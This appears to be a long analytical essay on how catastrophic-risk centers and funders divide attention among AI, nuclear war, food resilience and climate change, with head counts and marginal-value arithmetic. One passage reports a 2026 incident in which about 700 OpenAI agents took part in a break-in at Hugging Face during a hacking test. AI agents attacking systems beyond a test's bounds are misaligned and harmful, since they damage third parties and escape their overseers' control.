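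The cut at the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best-documented case of crowding out, though AI probably doesn't account for all of it. Even Denkenberger, whose field is resilience, thinks AI safety should get more money in total. But he thinks the next dollar would do about as much good in resilience as in AI safety, because resilience is such a small field.

ALLFED has also begun to cite AI as a reason for its work. Its 2023 appeal was about nuclear war, pandemics and collapsing infrastructure. Its 2025 appeals add that AI could raise nuclear tensions, help people design crop diseases, and enable cyberattacks that cut off electricity. These are plausible reasons to prepare, but donors' preferences give ALLFED a motive to stress them. Citing AI hasn't yet brought back its main donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose themed rounds for 2026 cover climate change, animal welfare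 and human self-enhancement, but not nuclear war or food.

### Does the older nuclear literature excuse the centers?

The existential-risk literature contains little work on nuclear war, partly because nuclear specialists already had their own literature. They mostly study how to deter an attack, verify a treaty or stop a crisis from escalating. Few study whether civilization would recover from a nuclear war, and low estimates of the existential risk from one, such as Ord's, give people who care only about extinction little reason to take up the question.

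A nuclear specialist could fairly argue that the broad-mandate centers add little. Arms control depends on technical detail and long relationships with officials, which a center with one or two nuclear researchers can't easily match. Even the science of nuclear winter came mainly from climate researchers at ordinary universities. Focusing on extinction can also do harm if it makes a war that kills a hundred million people seem minor.

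Those who study the extreme outcomes answer that expertise in preventing a war does not help feed the survivors. Denkenberger describes ALLFED as the only organization devoted exclusively to preventing a collapse of the global food system. Disaster agencies plan for local failures, when food can be brought in from elsewhere, and an arms control institute has no reason to study volcanic eruptions, which could also cause a global collapse.

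Both sides are right, but about different work. When a center gives up arms control, it leaves the subject to people who know more about it. Food research has no comparable group to take it over. Jehn and colleagues found that, unlike most other subjects in the literature, it grew directly out of the founding texts on existential risk. The new nuclear donors may not fund it either. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) invites projects with a credible path to reducing nuclear dangers, and a plan to grow seaweed for food after a nuclear war has started would be hard to fit under that description.

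## The dispute over catastrophic climate change

Climate change, unlike food supply after a nuclear war, has a large research field outside the broad-mandate centers. It is also a close second to AI as a topic in the literature on catastrophic risk. Many longtermists still give it low priority because it already receives a lot of money and seems very unlikely to cause human extinction. Critics reply that few people have studied the worst cases, and that looking only for a direct route to extinction misses most of the danger.

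### The case for giving climate change less

John Halstead set out the case in detail in *Climate Change and Longtermism*, a 2022 report he wrote as research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead now works at GovAI. He estimated that philanthropists spent about $10 billion a year on climate change and society as a whole about $1 trillion. The philanthropic figure is nearly thirty times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

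Halstead begins with emissions. Many older studies used RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions stay very high all century. He thinks cheaper clean energy and new policies have made that scenario unlikely, and that RCP4.5, a medium-low scenario, is the most probable one under current policies. He also estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, not the 5 or 10 trillion that some researchers assumed.

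Halstead estimates that current policies will most likely lead to warming of 2.7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5 percent chance of 4 °C and well under a 1 percent chance of 6 °C. He finds it hard to imagine how people could burn all the recoverable fossil fuels, but if they did, he would expect about 7 °C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C.

The economic models Halstead trusts most estimate that 4 °C of warming would reduce world output by about 5 percent, but he expects income per person to rise several times over this century. Harvests would suffer, but better farming would still leave the average person with more to eat than today. Poor countries near the equator would bear most of the harm, and some might end up worse off than they are now. Other models put the loss at 4 °C nearer 25 percent, though Halstead doubts their statistical assumptions.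 He also admits that his preferred models leave out conflict and tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly.

Halstead could not get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming above 1 in 100,000. Several times in the distant past, global temperatures were at least 17 °C higher than now without killing all life. For indirect effects, mainly war between great powers, his best guess was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get the risk above 1 in 1,000. He says almost no research exists on many of the inputs to his model of indirect effects.

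Ord's figure for climate change, 1 in 1,000, is a hundred times Halstead's best guess for the indirect effects, but the two estimates are not independent. Ord relied partly on unpublished research by Halstead, according to Torres (2022), so a mistake in that research could have affected both of the estimates that longtermists cite most often. Not everyone who studies catastrophic risk accepts them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review of *The Precipice* criticizes Ord for being too dismissive of climate change. The institute cites this review on its page for Baum (2024), *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

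### Is high warming under-studied?

Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that research cannot rule out a climate catastrophe if it rarely considers one. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has noted that few estimates of total damage exist for that range. Kemp also co-wrote an analysis of the words in IPCC reports, which found that the reports give warming of 3 °C and above less coverage than its likelihood would justify. In a review of research on climate and health, only 189 of 2,143 papers (9 percent) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

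Kemp and colleagues offer several explanations. Governments have set targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, so researchers study those levels of warming. Climate scientists are wary of sounding alarmist, and the IPCC's need for consensus makes them more cautious. A chain of disasters is also harder to model than a single one.

Halstead flatly rejects the idea that climate science ignores warming above 3 °C, and describes the literature on warming up to 4.4 °C as rich and voluminous. Halstead's and Kemp's claims are compatible, because a field can publish a lot about 4 °C and still publish less than the danger deserves. The health review is better evidence for Kemp's side than the word counts, because it covers the specific outcomes in dispute. A gap in the research is a reason for further study, but it doesn't show that researchers will find a catastrophe.

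Kemp and colleagues propose four topics for research:

- What the Earth would be like in the long run under extreme warming, and whether warming could cause a mass extinction.
- How warming could kill or sicken people in very large numbers, mainly through famine, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases that insects and other animals carry.
- How fragile societies are, including how one failure could set off others and how people's responses could make matters worse.
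- How to combine the results with what is known about other global dangers.

Some of the existing findings are worrying. In the four regions that produce the most maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent at 2 °C of warming to 86 percent at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues also project that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with 30 million today. That projection assumes that the population grows rapidly and that warming reaches about 2.8 °C by around then, decades earlier than Halstead expects.

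They disagree about the risk from cloud loss for a similar reason. Some simulations suggest that low clouds over the oceans could break up if carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 parts per million, adding roughly 8 °C of warming. Kemp and colleagues write that concentrations could approach this level by the end of the century. Halstead takes the simulations seriously but cannot find a plausible path to that level from 2022's 415 parts per million, so the disagreement is mostly about future energy use.

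### How one failure could lead to others

A single weather event can do more harm if another follows. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys a region's power lines just before a deadly heat wave, when people need fans and air conditioning. They compare a possible climate crisis to the financial crash of 2007 and 2008, which spread because banks and countries were closely connected. They add that people might cope with warming in normal times but not after a nuclear war, when survivors would have to grow food in a harsher climate. Halstead agrees with this last point.

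In 2021 Simon Beard and six colleagues, most of them at the Cambridge center, admitted that nobody had yet described a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They compared the subject to research on nuclear war before the early 1980s, when the theory of nuclear winter gave researchers something definite to test. Their candidate mechanism is a "global systems death spiral", in which warming damages the ecosystems that farming depends on, for instance by reducing the number of pollinating insects. The resulting food shortages weaken governments and lead to conflict. Weakened governments stop protecting ecosystems, which harms farming further.

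Halstead objected that they had overstated the threat to food. The studies they cited typically found losses of up to 20 percent for major crops at 5 °C of warming, while other studies projected that better farming would raise yields by 25 to 150 percent by 2050. The team replied that they were worried about sudden shocks to a food system already under strain. Halstead's figures are a good reason not to fear that the world will gradually run out of food, but they are much less relevant to a single year in which several harvests fail and governments panic.

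Beard's spiral is a hypothesis, so *Re-framing the threat of global warming* (Richards, Lupton and Allwood, 2021) looked for data on its links. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used evidence from 1990 onward. Nine were about starvation, 20 about deaths in conflict and 12 about emigration. The researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, then merged the 41 diagrams into one with 39 variables and 105 links, each marked to show whether its two variables move in the same direction or in opposite directions. Some links form loops. For example, food insecurity can cause conflict, which disrupts the food supply and makes food insecurity worse. Software counted 32,000 loops in the merged diagram.

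That number is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts routes through a diagram regardless of their strength, and some loops dampen a problem instead of amplifying it. A thick line means that many studies examined a link, not that the effect is large. Richards and colleagues found evidence for many of the early steps, but no study that connected starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a modern society, since no modern society has collapsed in the way that ancient ones did.

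### One scenario, two verdicts

Halstead asks how likely climate change is to cause an existential catastrophe and compares that likelihood with estimates for other risks. Kemp and colleagues instead divide any risk into four parts. The hazard is the damaging event, such as a drought. Exposure is who and what lies in its path. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. The response is what people do about the hazard, which may reduce the harm or add to it.

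Suppose drought ruins the harvest in several major grain regions in the same year, and the shortage eventually leads to a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The chances below are invented. Each applies to this century and assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Part of the risk | Without further warming | With 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several major harvests fail together | Hazard | 20% | 60% |
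| India and Pakistan are among the countries short of food | Exposure | 50% | 50% |
| The shortage causes a serious crisis between them | Vulnerability | 10% | 10% |
| Their leaders let the crisis become a nuclear war | Response | 2% | 2% |
| All four happen | | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Warming adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear war that Xia, Robock and colleagues estimate could leave between 255 million and 2.5 billion people without food. In a ranking of single hazards, this added risk would normally be counted under nuclear weapons rather than climate change.

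Attributing part of the risk of such a war to climate change could be reasonable, but it would barely change the estimate of extinction risk from climate change. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction, warming would add only 4 in 10 million to the chance of extinction. The scenario also adds little to the risk of catastrophe. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, a hundred times what warming adds here. Climate change would need many such pathways to rival nuclear weapons as a cause of global catastrophe.

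Dividing the risk into four parts is more useful for deciding what to do. A grain reserve that halved the chance of a crisis would cut the risk by 0.03 points, almost as much as preventing the extra warming. So would a hotline between the two governments that halved the chance of escalation. Halstead reaches a similar conclusion by his own method. He thinks working directly on relations between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and China, would do more to prevent a great-power war than working on climate change.

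He also objects, fairly, to applying this method only to climate change. Other risks have indirect effects too, and he expects risks with larger direct effects to have larger indirect ones. A center that traces how drought could lead to war should also trace the indirect effects of AI and engineered pathogens before it compares those risks with climate change.

### Values, methods and donors

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) extended the criticism to the whole study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge center, were criticizing their own field. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and rests on three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that ways of living beyond the human are worth exploring. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, no matter who has it. Strong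 longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach full technological maturity. By that standard, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would accept this. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They argue that it is risky for a field concerned with everyone's survival to rely on an unpopular view, though they don't claim that such a view must be false.

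Halstead is a longtermist, but he argues that AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war would still deserve priority over climate change if only people now alive mattered, because these threats could kill a large part of humanity within decades and receive less attention. His ranking therefore depends less on those values than the criticism suggests, though it still relies on forecasts of AI risk that informed people dispute.

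Cremer and Kemp criticize the field's methods, saying it ignores advances in risk assessment, sorts risks into arbitrary categories and recommends dangerous countermeasures. They want researchers to separate the study of how extinction could happen from the study of how bad it would be, and they want the public to have more say in policy. Public deliberation would settle only part of the argument over priorities, because it could show which losses people most want to avoid but not how likely a cloud feedback or an uncontrolled AI system is.

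Their paper also reports that by December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. AI received 59 percent of the total, a year before ChatGPT came out. The figures show how much the field depended on one funder with a clear preference, but not that the funder influenced anyone's conclusions. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a later version of the paper, also says that the dominant approach suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

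Cremer described the reaction in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments, some of them about whether funders would turn against the pair and their institutions. She called for breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and paying for critical work. One commenter, apparently a grantmaker, regretted their fears and said such criticism would not count against those who made it. Another argued that funders have a duty to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm, and someone replied that this would give funders the kind of power the paper objected to.

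The grantmaker's assurance is welcome, but it doesn't cover every donor. Cremer's account also comes from one side. Kemp later published more criticism of the field's definitions in *Climate Endgame*, so the fear did not stop him. It may have stopped others, since nobody would know about papers that researchers decided not to write.

### Facts, definitions and the next dollar

The central forecast for warming has changed little since 2022. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully carried out their pledges. The current-policies projection is close to Halstead's 2.7 °C and supports his view that the highest emissions scenarios are unlikely. However, warming only slightly above that projection would cross the 3 °C threshold for what Kemp and colleagues call extreme.

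The evidence on tipping points is more mixed. In October 2025, a large international team led by Tim Lenton, who also co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, which the team put at a central estimate of 1.2 °C of warming. Losing the reefs would be terrible for the people who depend on them, but it would not endanger civilization.

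A shutdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north would be far more dangerous, because it could weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. Halstead reported a 1 to 5 percent chance of this in models with 4 °C of warming and suspected the true risk was higher. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the currents weakened but kept flowing in 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked past 2100 and found shutdowns in many simulations with high emissions and some with low ones. Most forecasts in this debate stop at 2100, so they could miss the worst of the damage.

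Estimates of climate risk also rest on much better data than estimates for AI. *Existential Change* (Beard and Kemp, 2024) describes climate change as one of the most thoroughly studied risks. Halstead can give a low figure partly because geologists know what happened when the planet was hotter. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so a higher estimate for AI reflects greater uncertainty and perhaps also greater danger.

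Researchers also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic consider ten million deaths enough for a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues require the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Halstead focuses mainly on extinction or permanent collapse. A climate-driven famine that killed 50 million people would meet only the first standard. Climate research cannot determine which standard a center should use.

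Even people who agreed on the facts and the definition could disagree about money. Halstead wants governments and companies to spend more on climate change and helped set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge. He claims only that an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere. One commenter objected that his report made the other risks look more neglected than they are, since governments spend billions on biodefense and give nuclear weapons a lot of attention. Halstead agreed to correct this.

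Halstead's $1 trillion figure is also a poor guide for a research center, because very little of that money pays for research on how warming could lead to a global disaster. He calls the indirect risks under-researched and says that scholars have studied climate's link to civil conflict far more than its link to war between states. A center could reasonably employ two people on that question and leave work on solar panels to others. It should not justify their salaries by citing the total harm of climate change, since their work could prevent only a small part of it.

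Such research could soon matter to governments, which may consider spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Kemp and colleagues warn that this could improve the typical outcome but make the worst one more severe, because temperatures would jump if a war or collapse stopped the spraying. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, but the panel chose cities for the only special report in its current cycle. Its next main assessment will have a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points in the Earth system, but that leaves much of the work on wars, food shocks and failing states to others.

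## Whether AI risk is still neglected

Halstead would spend the next dollar on something other than climate change, largely because climate change already receives so much money. AI risk used to be clearly neglected by comparison, because hardly anyone worked on it. At least ten times as many people work on it now.

### From under 100 people to over 1,000

In an early profile for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin wrote that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on controlling advanced AI, so each new researcher expanded the field by more than 1 percent. He gave the problem 15 points out of 16 for scale and 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. The field's small size was therefore only part of his case, but it was the part most likely to change. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020, while companies spent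 billions making AI more capable.

| Date | People | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 80,000 Hours | 300 (range 100 to 1,500) | Staff listed in a database called AI Watch |
| December 2022, 80,000 Hours | 400 (range 200 to 1,000) | Combination of three estimates |
| 2022, separate count | 400 | Staff at known organizations |
| September 2025, update of that count | 1,100 | Staff at known organizations |
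| 2026, 80,000 Hours | "A few thousand" | Own estimate, allowing for people the 2025 count missed |

80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 people because it used a better method, not because hiring had surged. The new figure still depended heavily on judgment, since the three estimates behind it had averages between 196 and 580 for technical research alone.

The separate count comes from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). For the 2025 update, its author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on AI safety. He arrived at about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the original estimate. About half of the 500 work at organizations founded before 2022, so part of the fivefold rise in the governance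 group may come from counting more generously.

Individual entries in the 2025 list can be far off. It gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a researcher there counted about 18. It gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre 25, but one of the centre's staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The research group Apart appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Several readers thought the total of 1,100 was too low because the list leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also calls 1,100 an undercount. Its own estimate of a "few thousand" covers all the major AI risks, so part of the increase comes from a wider definition.

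### Governments and companies join in

Much of the recent growth has come from sources other than philanthropy. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. These three bodies had 135 people in the 2025 count, about an eighth of the total. The European Union has also been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and some American state laws now require audits of AI developers. Such rules create a need for staff, both at companies to comply and in governments to check compliance.

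Concern has also spread within AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter about the technology, about as many people as the 2025 count found in the entire field. Signing a letter doesn't make someone a safety researcher, but it suggests that a safety team can now find allies among its colleagues. New donors, including the OpenAI Foundation, have promised sums that few would have expected when the whole field spent $50 million.

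Not all of these people work on catastrophic risks, so counting them all makes AI look less neglected than the part of it Wiblin had in mind.

### What growth does to the next dollar

If each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, benefit grows with the logarithm of resources:

benefit = size of the problem × solvability × ln(resources)

Solvability is another name for tractability. Differentiating gives the value of one more dollar:

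value of the next dollar = size of the problem × solvability ÷ resources

If resources rise tenfold and nothing else changes, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. The same holds for people. The table applies the formula to AI, taking "a few thousand" people as 3,000.

| What grew | Before | After | Value of the next unit, if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2022 to 2025 | 400 | 1,100 | 36% of what it was |
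| People, Wiblin's profile to 2026 | Under 100 | 3,000 | About 3% or less |
| Dollars a year, 2020 to 2025 | $50 million | $351 million | 14% |
| Dollars a year, 2020 to 2026 | $50 million | Over $1 billion | Less than 5% |

The two later dollar figures cover only Coefficient Giving's budget for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so total spending grew more than the table shows. But some of the 2026 money will pay for several years of work.

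Many people now think the danger is greater than they thought in 2020. Carlsmith has raised his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI from 5 percent to above 10 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. But if his estimate doubled while spending rose twentyfold, the next dollar still does only a tenth as much good as it did in 2020. Because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, someone who started at Ord's 10 percent could offset a tenfold rise in spending only by concluding that catastrophe was certain. Offsetting a larger rise would also require the problem to have become more solvable.

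Solvability may have risen somewhat, since researchers can now run safety experiments on capable systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes newer models as better aligned by several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Have we already lost?* (2026) lists several ambitious research programs that were trying to solve large parts of the problem in 2024, and concludes that none has had major success. A tenfold gain in solvability seems inconsistent with both accounts.

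Returns may not be logarithmic. A field may need a minimum number of people before it achieves much, and below that number each newcomer could be worth more than the last. The 80,000 Hours researcher who produced the estimate of 400 said that, judging by similar problems in the past, a few thousand people seemed minimally sufficient. By 80,000 Hours' latest estimate, the field may already have reached that size. Anyone who used this argument in 2022 should expect diminishing returns to set in about now.

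### Which assumptions keep AI ahead

AI risk can remain the top priority even if additional funding does less good than it used to, because the next dollar might do even less good elsewhere. Engineered pathogens are the closest comparison, since fewer than 200 people are thought to work full-time on the catastrophic risks from them. If the two problems are equally solvable, dividing the estimated risk from each by the number of people working on it gives a rough ranking.

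| Estimates used | AI, 1,100 people | AI, 3,000 people | Engineered pathogens, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 91 | 33 | 165 |
| Experts, extinction | 27 | 10 | 50 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Each figure is in chances in a million per person in the field. On Ord's numbers, one more person would do more good in biosecurity than in AI, although Ord rates AI three times as dangerous. The experts' estimates lead to the same conclusion. One more person would do more good in AI only on the superforecasters' figures, because superforecasters consider engineered pathogens so unlikely to cause extinction.

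After MacArthur left the nuclear field, foundations were giving it roughly $30 million a year, about a twelfth of Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2025. Ord estimates that AI risk is a hundred times nuclear risk, which would make AI the better use of the next dollar by a wide margin. But if AI risk is about five times as large, as the 2022 tournament's forecasts imply, the next dollar should go to nuclear work.

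These comparisons leave out most of what governments spend on disease and nuclear security, and most of what companies spend on AI safety. Counting public health budgets would move pathogens down the ranking. Even so, whether AI ranks first now depends on whose probabilities one uses and who is counted. With a field of 100 people, AI would have ranked first in every row of the table above.

### Why defenders still call the field small

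People who argue that AI risk is still neglected usually compare it with problems that society already takes seriously. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, compares its estimate of a few thousand people working on AI risk with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is similarly confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. This is a strong argument for governments to spend more on AI risk, but it is less helpful to a center choosing between AI and nuclear winter, because nuclear winter has far fewer specialists than AI risk.

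They also compare safety with the effort to build more powerful systems. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside spending on capability. However, estimates of companies' safety staff vary widely. Around the time of Olson's column, one estimate put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, whereas the 2025 count had put it at 25. Olson's tally also mixed different kinds of job, such as removing abusive posts and testing whether a model deceives its users.

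Spending on AI capabilities affects the value of an extra dollar spent on safety only indirectly, because the formula for that value does not include it. Such spending increases the danger and leaves less time to deal with it. It can also make safety work harder, because a test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Researchers who have to keep starting again solve less of the problem per year, which lowers the value of hiring them, while the growing danger raises it.

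The incidents of 2026 are the defenders' best evidence that the problem is unsolved. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, according to METR. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in September, after further trouble, it paused training of its most capable models. It is unreasonable after this to call the remaining work routine. But a shortage of donations was probably not the cause, since the failures happened at one of the richest companies in the field, which could have hired almost anyone.

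These events do support the value of outside scrutiny, which is still scarce. *Have we already lost?* argues that the safety community has concentrated its talent in Anthropic, which by 2024 was probably already using more of it than any other organization. METR and Apollo Research, which test other companies' models, had 31 and 19 people in the 2025 count. An independent researcher can publish findings that embarrass a developer, and regulators have more reason to trust those findings. An additional independent researcher may therefore be more valuable than the size of the whole field suggests.

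The shortage also differs by experience, with senior people harder to find than newcomers. AI safety fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the 2025 count found working in the field, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Yet organizations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety.

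### What a small general center can add

Critics of the shift can accept all of this and still doubt that a broad-mandate center should do the work. In the 2025 count, the Cambridge existential risk center has three people working on AI, about 0.3 percent of the total. GovAI has 40 full-time staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, founded in 2019, calls itself the largest research organization working on AI policy. Some of its staff read Chinese and others have national security experience. In 2025, its staff analyzed nearly 3,000 contract awards to learn how China's military was buying AI.

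A center with three AI researchers can't do that. It also can't easily move into areas where AI overlaps with other risks, because specialized bodies work there too. CSET, for example, has its own biotechnology team, which briefed congressional staff and wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

A center that hired three people to work on AI would expand a field of 1,100 by 0.3 percent. Hiring them for a subject with only 30 specialists, as some parts of research on food after a disaster might have, would expand it by 10 percent. If both subjects are equally solvable, the AI hires do more good only if AI carries at least 37 times as much risk as the smaller subject. Even if the smaller subject covered all nuclear risk, Ord's estimates would meet that condition, but the tournament's would not.

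The critics argue from comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least compared with others. A center's staff might be excellent at AI policy but still more useful doing other work, if GovAI could do the AI policy almost as well and nobody else would do the other work. Comparing risks is an obvious example of such work. An institute that works only on AI has little reason to ask whether AI deserves less money, and 80,000 Hours, which used to investigate many problems, has largely stopped doing so.

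The head counts are hard to interpret without similar figures for other causes, which a reader asked for when the 2022 count came out. No one seems to have counted the people working on AI, pathogens, nuclear war and food under the same rules. Two researchers could probably do it in a few months, and donors could then stop comparing AI researchers with the entire staff of the World Health Organization.

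Comparative advantage is only a limited reason for a center to avoid AI. A center can't compare AI with other risks unless someone on its staff understands AI, and people who do are hard to keep if they aren't allowed to do their own research. A university center is also independent of the AI companies, which is an advantage when those companies employ so many of the experts. And a subject may have only 30 specialists because no one will fund it. ALLFED lost half its budget even though its comparative advantage was as clear as that of any group in the field.

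### Neglected questions within a crowded field

AI as a whole may no longer be neglected while many questions within it still are. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens work on many of the other risks from AI. The 2025 count of technical organizations is just as uneven.

| Main subject of the organization | People |
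|---|---|
| Interpretability, or how models reach their outputs | 122 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 100 |
| Control, or limiting the harm a hostile model could do | 11 |
| Agent foundations, the mathematics of goal-directed systems | 8 |
| Preventing bad institutions or values from being locked in | 2 |

The count puts each organization under one subject, so all 40 of Anthropic's listed researchers appear under interpretability even though many do other work. The smaller figures are probably too low for the same reason.

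80,000 Hours' list of "emerging priorities" includes the moral status of digital minds, the use of AI to improve decisions, the governance of space, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines take over their roles. Some of these would matter even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Extreme concentration of power, which 80,000 Hours now ranks among its core problems, would also matter in that case, because a small group that controlled an obedient AI workforce would need cooperation from far fewer people.

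Another example is a workshop CSET held in 2025 on AI systems that automate AI research. CSET held it because the subject was central among insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations". The people building the systems were already paying attention to the question, but legislators lacked analysis they could use.

Lists of research priorities are a poor guide to which questions are neglected. A subject can be a priority because it needs many more people, or because it is so useful that many people should keep working on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and building secure testing facilities. Evaluation already has some of the largest teams in the field.

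A low head count can also mean that people tried a question and gave up. According to the 2025 list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once the main center for agent foundations, ended its technical work in 2024. Other questions are hard to study. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine has experiences that matter morally, so doubling the number of researchers might achieve little.

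A question that few people study can be worth choosing even if it accounts for little of the total risk, though, as long as researchers can make progress on it. If 1,000 people work on alignment and control and 25 work on the concentration of power, the next researcher does more good working on the concentration of power as long as it is equally solvable and more than a fortieth as dangerous. That work also needs historians, lawyers and political scientists, whom a broad-mandate center is more likely to employ than an AI laboratory is.
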